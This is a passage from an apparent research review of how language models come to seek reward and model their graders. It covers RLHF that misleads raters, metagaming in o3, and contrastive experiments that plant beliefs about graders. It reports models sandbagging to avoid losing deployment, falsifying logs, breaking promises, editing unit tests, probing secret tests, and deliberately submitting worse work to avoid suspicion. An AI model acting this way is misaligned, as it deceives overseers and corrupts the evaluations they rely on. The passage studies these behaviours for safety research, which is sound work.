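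Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at every major stage of training to find out when sycophancy appears. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

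The largest later increase they recorded came from a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions from 81.8% after preference training to 93.5%. A reward for correct answers should give a model no direct reason to flatter anyone, so an increase in sycophancy during training is not by itself evidence of approval-seeking. But the preference stage in these models used methods that learn directly from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Long optimisation against a separate grader, which that stage did not include, gives a model more opportunity to find the grader's weaknesses.

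### When training misled human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on persuasive errors. It tests whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train a language model to score well on it. The researchers used 7-billion-parameter models and two tasks in which they knew the correct answers but raters would have trouble finding them.

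In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, while the other had learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

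All the training rewards were automatic and applied to whole outputs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Rater errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
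|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, raters were wrong more than half the time.

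The raters kept trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models improved at the tasks while their mistakes misled people far less often. This comparison is strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make errors more convincing.

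When answering the questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the original model often contradicted itself. The trained model's programs were harder to read than the original's and had fewer separate functions. One of them passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

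The invented grader passed 30% of plausible invalid steps, but these results suggest that such a rate can rise during training. If it rose by 24 percentage points, as the rate for the questions did, bluffing would earn more reward than honest attempts whenever the model had less than a 54% chance of finding a valid step, instead of 28%.

Wen and colleagues show an effect on raters but do not show that the model meant to mislead them. The reward for passing simple tests could by itself have selected for programs that pass them. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a hidden trigger. On the RLHF model, the probe Wen and colleagues tried did little better than chance. Either the model had no internal state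 resembling deliberate deception, or the probe couldn't detect it.

A rater who judges one step at a time, or who has more time, might do better than these raters, who had a few minutes to judge a whole argument or program. But a single step can contain an invented statistic, and even myopic training would reward that step if the statistic persuaded the rater.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related change in language. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase from the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The evaluator again rated whole responses, and the increases do not show what the model was trying to do.

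### Reasoning towards a fixed conclusion

Persuasive but wrong reasoning can also develop when no one rewards the reasoning. In psychology, motivated reasoning means favouring arguments for a conclusion one already wants to reach. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, as scored by another copy of the model. In four others, they used a program to reward it for recommending a particular kind of choice, such as a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward did not directly depend on the reasoning.

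The researchers then gave the model written principles that conflicted with its training. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs received principles favouring long-term benefit. As training progressed, the model broke its principles more often and increasingly wrote justifications for doing so. In one case, it chose the immediate payoff and played down the larger, later one, writing "I may not even need it in a year".

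Howe and Carroll tested whether these justifications would mislead a monitor by asking a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model, without the additional training, whether each answer followed the principles. They counted the cases where the monitor caught a violation when given only the answer but missed it when also given the reasoning. The count rose during training in every setting. When the monitor was Google's more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, there were at most two such cases among about 60 examples at any point in training.

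Each experiment ran only once, and in most settings the main prompts made rationalisation easier by asking the model what it thought was the right answer before it worked through the principles. When the researchers only told it to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. The model did not have to represent the monitor for motivated reasoning to increase. Howe and Carroll point out that the model's written reasoning could be an accurate record of how it reached its decision and still mislead, because the process itself was biased.

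The result therefore shows that a model can learn to produce persuasive arguments without being trained for approval. The training rewarded a conclusion, and the model's arguments for it happened to persuade a small monitor. If developers had then used that monitor's verdicts as step rewards, they would have rewarded the arguments that fooled it.

Models can also produce invalid reasoning without seeking approval. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that learned only from valid reasoning on grade-school mathematics and had no incentive to conceal anything. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers still came with invalid reasoning. To attribute invalid reasoning to approval-seeking, researchers would have to show that training for approval makes it more common or more convincing. Wen and colleagues made such a comparison for whole answers.

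### Does seeing the reasoning help a judge?

Judges who see the reasoning behind an answer have more chances to find a mistake, but they also read more text that could persuade them. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked language-model judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning. They didn't train any models, so their results show how judges respond to naturally written reasoning, not what a model would learn from the judges' verdicts.

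On one set of factual questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. The figures below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
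| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Seeing the reasoning made the weaker judges more lenient, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more errors. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected nearly half of the right answers. Its accuracy improved partly because greater strictness helps when most answers are wrong. Leniency similarly raised accuracy on easy arithmetic problems, where 94% of answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.2% to 94.6% after it saw the reasoning, because it accepted nearly every answer.

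When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to pass the answers. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because its arguments sounded plausible even when they were wrong. A capable judge may therefore lose some of its advantage when the model it grades is also capable.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning. Four such facts at the beginning reduced Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 91% to 61%, but the same facts at the end reduced it only to 86%. The judge evidently used fluency as evidence of correctness and gave it more weight near the beginning. The researchers did not let the judges reason before giving a verdict, and reasoning first might have made them more careful.

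People can also benefit from seeing the reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

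| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them, but their results are more favourable to reasoning than this conclusion implies. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. People who saw arguments for and against an answer were just as accurate and accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain differences of a few percentage points. As in the study by Tu and colleagues, no model was trained on the raters' judgements,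 so the reasoning was not under pressure to become more persuasive.

People also find some types of error more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one piece of reasoning each about a moral situation shown in an image and a short text. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning. Readers reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% when it contained an invented detail, and only 39% when it left out something important. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% but barely changed how much readers said they trusted the model.

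Language models had the same difficulty with omissions, which were also the most common errors in the ordinary output of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. Grading steps separately may not help with these errors, because a grader who scores each written step can penalize a missing one only by marking down a later step that relies on it.

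## Do trained models reason about their graders?

Persuasive errors aren't evidence of reward-seeking, because selection alone can produce them. To find evidence, researchers can read a model's reasoning, look inside the network, or change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Studies from 2026 used all three methods. They found that some models reason about their graders, and that a model's beliefs about its grader can affect whether it keeps a promise. None of these models is known to have been trained on step rewards.

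### Metagaming in OpenAI's o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) describes models reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task as presented. It calls this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one example, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway, but reasoned that a monitor might see it and decided to obey. In another, a model tried to work out whether hidden tests would detect how it had got around a requirement.

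The definition is deliberately broad. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. Metagaming can also lead to good behaviour, as in the first example. But if the task itself describes all the grading and oversight, reasoning about them doesn't count as metagaming.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. This part aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. It did not include alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A language model read o3's reasoning and flagged metagaming, which became more common during the training in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to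 20.6% in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tasks.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming. In Log Falsification, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Its reasoning stayed about the same length during training, while metagaming increased steadily. Incentives did affect the increase, so the model was not simply commenting more often on every test. In Sandbagging QA, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above a threshold, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. When the researchers changed the rule so that a score below the threshold would prevent deployment, this reasoning did not increase.

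Some of the metagaming was hard to recognise because the model called graders and overseers outside the task names such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". It used such terms more often as training went on. The researchers found them only by reading many transcripts, so a search for words such as "grader" would have missed some cases.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't claim that metagaming is harmful in itself. The late version of o3 searched its environment for a grader more often than the early one, but in the test where it metagamed about a safety board's survey, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. They also found no sign of the villainous persona that other researchers have produced by training models on bad behaviour, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training.

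### After safety training

OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied widely between tests.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task (will the model claim to have done a task that can't be done?) | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
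| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The drop in Log Falsification, to almost no falsified records, may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons. It may instead mean that the model learned to reason about oversight without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell which was true.

They suggest one reason metagaming could survive safety training. Suppose a model expects its grader to reward finishing a task at any cost, and safety training then penalises it for lying. The model could learn to value honesty, or it could just learn that this kind of grader penalises lying. The second change may be smaller and therefore easier to learn. In Sandbagging QA, the released model deliberately underperformed more often than before, and its reasoning suggested it did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment.

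Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, as far as anyone has measured. OpenAI searched recent traffic for it, and human reviewers who checked the flagged cases confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from Codex, the company's coding tool, and about 0.03% of model turns sampled from ChatGPT. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. The true rates could also be higher, because these include only metagaming that a model wrote down and a monitor flagged.

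### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research give this as one reason not to measure reward-seeking by reading transcripts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They ran two checkpoints from o3's capabilities training (versions of the model saved partway through) on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model aimed at the grader without having written about it.

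Conversely, a model sometimes considers a dozen theories about how a task is graded and then takes an action that fits several of them. A reader of its reasoning can't tell whether those theories influenced the action.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* instead describes a test that puts a claim about the reward into the prompt. The prompt asks for a number, and text beside the instruction hints that an odd number will earn a reward, although the instruction calls for something else. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It did this when the hint was labelled as a score or a grade but not when it was labelled as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't following every hint it saw. It also decoded a hint written in an obscure programming language that is very hard to read. When prompts warned that a person would read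 the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions, the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, and in some transcripts it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint gave weight to anything that looked like a reward. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that reasoned it should side with the user because graders would reward that. The model was reward-seeking, but the test would have recorded it as loyal to the user. Their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that tests of this kind can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

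### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Their own method changes the model's beliefs through training. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, that treat a false claim as fact, then fine-tune the model on them. If this works, the model uses the claim as background knowledge, much as it uses other facts from its training, and has less reason to suspect a test. The documents describe only what a grader or another party prefers. They never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model being tested might simply copy the behavior.

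If the documents claim that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) over longer for-loops, and the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please them. One model did make this kind of inference. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

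To separate these explanations, the researchers put the grader in conflict with another party:

1. They make two copies of the same model.
2. They fine-tune the first copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
3. They fine-tune the second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

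Let $f$ be the feature they count, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of $f$ in the copy that learned that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party doesn't, the gap is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

In a made-up example, if the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that follows users and about zero for one that ignores both the user and the grader.

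When a model does something almost always or almost never, the rate has little room to move, so differences in percentage points can be misleading. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting.

The researchers tested three choices of coding style: whether to use comprehensions, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches errors or stops when one occurs. They compared the preferences of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each party's preference appeared in about 4,600 documents, and they matched the amount of text between parties.

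To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other coding tests, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

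Højmark and colleagues blame that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. The explanation is plausible because training did move the model towards favouring users, but not far enough. However, they also had to revise the documents and the fine-tuning procedure many times before the method worked reliably. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or it may not have absorbed the documents.

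### Which party o3 followed

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, making 36 fine-tuned copies of each. On average over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the early ones did when it conflicted with users, the leadership or EU law. The checkpoints differed comparatively little when two of those three conflicted with each other. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on two of the main tests, one of which used realistic programming exercises.

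A later checkpoint might be better at learning and recalling documents. The small changes between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recall what it has learned. They concluded that neither was enough to explain the increase.

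The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a tool to finish its task but has to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

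| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, and it made a promise and broke it. In a second test, based on Log Falsification, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

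The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% figure does not mean that they taught it to lie. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty reduced broken promises to 9%, even though they also claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The same reward-seeking therefore made one copy dishonest and the other mostly honest. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original had, and the researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty brought the subject to mind.

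These results come from one training run, and each figure comes from a single fine-tuned copy tested about 300 times. To estimate how much chance matters, the researchers repeated one coding-style experiment five times on a smaller model, and the final rates differed by only 4 points. The repeated runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 16 and 78 points.

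### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided two further models for the experiment. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on programming tasks, rewarding them for passing unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Such reward hacking can be a narrow habit, so Højmark and colleagues checked whether the training had also made the models more sensitive to beliefs about graders.

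For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently noticed that its version of gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and wrote about it more explicitly. The documents also described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

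The documents did not mention editing tests, and quotation marks and comprehensions are unrelated to it, so a narrow habit of editing tests could not have produced these gaps. The result suggests that learning to exploit one grader can make a model more inclined to please graders in general, at least in coding tasks.

### System cards and outside tests

Several system cards from 2026 (developers' reports on how they tested a new model) describe reasoning about graders, and Højmark and colleagues review this evidence. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In a case involving Claude Mythos Preview,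 the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Anthropic's card for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, suggests that hidden awareness can be common in some environments. In coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, about 24% of training episodes showed it, according to a summary by the website Digital Applied (2026). In 6%, the model was trying to exploit the grader. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance through hedging and remarks about its own transparency, but not the code itself. Højmark and colleagues report that weakening the internal representation of a grader also lowered the reward the model earned. The representation therefore influenced the model's behaviour, though perhaps mostly its style.

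A model can know about a grader without trying to please it. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as measurements of reward-seeking. In one transcript in the card, a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be and decided to alert someone without interfering with the prescription. A model that cared only about the patient might have done the same, so it is hard to tell from the transcript whether Mythos 5 was trying to please a grader.

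Anthropic also tried to measure how often Mythos 5 recognises that it is in a test. Two methods read the model's internal activity, and a third asked the model afterwards how likely the situation was to have been a test. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly about which tests the model had recognised, so either there are several kinds of awareness or some of the measurements are poor. When the researchers weakened a representation associated with behaving differently under observation, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved somewhat more. But weakening some unrelated representations increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so this is only modest evidence that awareness of testing had improved the model's behaviour.

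Outside testers have seen models go beyond reasoning about a grader. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and that METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

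### Objections to the measurements

Some critics note that the planted preferences are odd. A company's leadership is unlikely to have a strict policy on quotation marks, and a model might give such a claim little weight even if it remembers it. If the documents about graders are more believable than those about the leadership, the method will exaggerate how far any model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that differences between documents could have this effect. But every checkpoint received the same documents, so those differences are less likely to explain the increase during training. The increase is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in any one model.

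Another objection is that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they may not show how the released o3 behaves. Such training might have taught them to put the developers' wishes first. In the toy environment, the released model followed reward hints less often than the late checkpoint, so the later training had some effect. But safety training does not always remove the tendency. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b had been through it and still favoured the grader by 33 points.

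Readers have also questioned the published transcripts, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked. A few striking passages can't show how often a model reasons this way. But the main results don't depend on the transcripts, because the contrastive method counts what models do in hundreds of attempts.

The most basic criticism is that metagaming may be ordinary good reasoning. A programmer who thinks about hidden tests, for example, may just be trying to write robust code. Any capable model has to infer where its input came from and what the person who wrote it wanted, so critics say researchers should expect a model to notice when a scenario is artificial. They also argue that "the task as presented" has no clear boundary, since a model can't know which of its thoughts the researchers will consider out of bounds.

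Schoen and Nitishinskaya partly agree, since they call metagaming broadly useful and not harmful in itself. The criticism does limit what their figures can show. A rate of 58.3% on the Impossible Coding Task doesn't mean that the model was trying to deceive anyone that often. But the criticism applies less to the contrastive experiments, where the documents described a conflict between what the grader would reward and what the developers wanted. In the honesty test, the late checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader would reward this, although it had also learned that the leadership demanded honesty. Trying to work out what the developers wanted would not explain that choice.

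Some critics accept these experiments but doubt that they describe everyday use. They distinguish fixed habits, such as a turn of phrase that graders once rewarded, from flexible pursuit of reward, which changes when the model learns something new about its grader. Critics who use these models every day mostly notice the habits, which persist even when the user asks the model to stop. People who leave models to work alone on long tasks report cheating more often. Both experiences fit Højmark and colleagues' view that a model can be reward-seeking in one kind of task and not in another. Their tests were mostly short programming tasks, so the results can't show how common reward-seeking is elsewhere.

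Researchers also disagree about why a model would pursue reward. In a discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that a scheming model would not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misalignment for very little gain. On this view, the late checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake. Another participant replied that developers rarely retrain a model over minor misbehaviour, so even a schemer might take the risk. The late checkpoint's reasoning was also so long and convoluted that it supported almost any interpretation. The contrastive method can't show which explanation is right because it classifies both kinds of model as reward-seeking.

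### How developers rewarded these models

Only Redwood's two models come with a clear account of the relevant rewards. Redwood rewarded finished programs that passed the tests, and Højmark and colleagues state that it used no process-based supervision. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please a particular party, but these learned by imitating selected transcripts, not from rewards. They suggest that outcome rewards were the main cause of reward-seeking in o3, but they did not test this hypothesis by comparing o3 with a model trained on other rewards. The Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol don't provide clear evidence about step rewards either, because their developers have not said that they used them.

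Redwood's models show that outcome rewards alone can make a model more sensitive to its beliefs about graders, so reward-seeking does not require step rewards. A developer who adds step rewards may also start with a model that already favours graders, as the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did. It is therefore reasonable to expect some reward-seeking in capable models trained on step rewards, even if the step rewards did not contribute to it.

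We can't tell from the evidence whether step rewards would strengthen or weaken the tendency. A step grader scores every step, so a model that can predict those scores has more opportunities to benefit. But myopic training would not reward multi-step hacks, such as using an early submission to learn about hidden tests. The type of grader also matters, because Redwood's models could edit the tests that scored them, whereas a model usually can't edit a process reward model and would have to find steps that the reward model scores too highly.

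A step grader reads the model's written reasoning, and it would probably mark down a step such as "the grader only runs the visible tests, so I can skip this case". The model might then stop looking for ways to satisfy the grader, or might only stop writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning may make it better at avoiding detection. After such training, a low rate of written metagaming would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent its grader. The contrastive method would be more informative because it measures what the model does.

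## Is modelling the grader the strategic thinking that step rewards were meant to prevent?

Predicting what a grader will accept takes some of the same abilities as planning to get good results by illegitimate means, because both require anticipating how someone will react. But a model may predict its grader's reaction only to earn a good score for its next step. Whether that is a minor fault or the start of something worse depends on how the model uses its prediction and why it seeks approval.

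### Four ways to please a grader

Suppose an AI agent plans repairs to a town's bridges, and an engineer scores each proposal before anyone acts on it. The engineer tends to score proposals higher when they cite an inspection report. The agent could come to cite these reports for any of four reasons.

| Case | Why the agent cites an inspection report |
|---|---|
| Habit | Proposals with citations scored well in training, so the agent now writes them |
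| Prediction | The agent's network estimates what the engineer will accept, and this estimate shapes the proposal |
| Planning | The agent considers several proposals, imagines the engineer's reaction to each and picks the one likely to score highest |
| Scheming | The agent wants high scores so that the town will later put it in charge of the budget, which it needs for goals of its own |

Every case except habit is reward-seeking, but only the last is scheming. Prediction can be a fixed calculation that the agent makes every time, whereas planning means searching for the proposal the engineer will like most.

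Real models may not fit neatly into one case. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model can reuse most of its reasoning about reward from one action to the next. An agent that once planned how to please the engineer could end up pleasing them out of habit.

Myopic training is meant to prevent plans that earn reward at later steps. The control-incentive theorem in *MONA* implies that this training removes the reward for such plans but still rewards the agent for writing whatever the engineer likes. Planning to win approval for a single proposal is therefore not the strategic thinking that the training is meant to prevent, but it could make that thinking easier to learn.

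### The human simulator

Prediction without planning is the least intuitive of the four cases. The best-known illustration is in the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. The AI must have some internal information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video.

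To extract this information, developers could train an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can give reliable answers only in simple situations, so the training data would come from those. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on such data. The direct translator converts the AI's internal information into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

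| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two rows, both reporters fit the data equally well. Any predictable human mistake then favours the human simulator. For example, if the people who label the data overlook a thief in one video out of a thousand, the direct translator contradicts that label while the human simulator reproduces it, so the human simulator fits the data slightly better.

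The human simulator may also be easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would make little use of that state. But the simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary more without becoming more honest. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this method is too.

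A model that writes reasoning steps has a similar choice between the step that its own information best supports and the step that will look best to a grader who lacks that information. The choice makes no difference when the grader judges correctly, but when the grader makes a predictable mistake, the step that looks best scores higher.

The human simulator has no goals and makes no plans, so it seems wrong to call it strategic. However, it can reward deception elsewhere in the system. If the AI that guards the vault uses the simulator's answers to choose its actions, its search will tend to find sequences that fool the camera, because those get good reports. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. They do not claim that real networks will learn human simulators.

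### When training favours a model of the grader

Representing a grader takes up some of a model's capacity, so training should favour it only when it earns more reward than a fixed habit would. Suppose one grader prefers short proposals, another prefers long ones, and each scores half of a model's work. With invented figures, a model with a fixed style might get 0.9 from one grader and 0.5 from the other, for an average of 0.7. A model that identifies the grader and adapts its style would get 0.9 from both.

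The advantage depends on how often each grader appears and how easy it is to tell them apart. Let $w$ be the share of work that goes to the more common grader, and let $p$ be the probability that the model identifies its grader correctly. A model that always writes for the more common grader scores $0.9w+0.5(1-w)$, and a model that adapts scores $0.9p+0.5(1-p)$. The gain from adapting is

$$0.4\,(p-w)$$

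If the model identifies the grader 80% of the time, it gains 0.12 when the two graders each do half the grading. It loses 0.06 when one of them does 95% of the grading, because it would do better to assume that grader every time. This suggests that a single, fixed process reward model puts less pressure on a model to represent its grader than a pool of raters with different tastes would.

Even with two graders, a model may score well by learning just two habits. If every task for the first grader mentions a word limit, the model can learn to write briefly when there is a limit and at length when there isn't. It will get 0.9 from both graders without representing either. Adding a third grader, with new tastes that the model could infer from the instructions, makes it easier to distinguish these habits from modelling the grader. The habits may not suit the third grader, while a model that considers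 what graders want can score well immediately.

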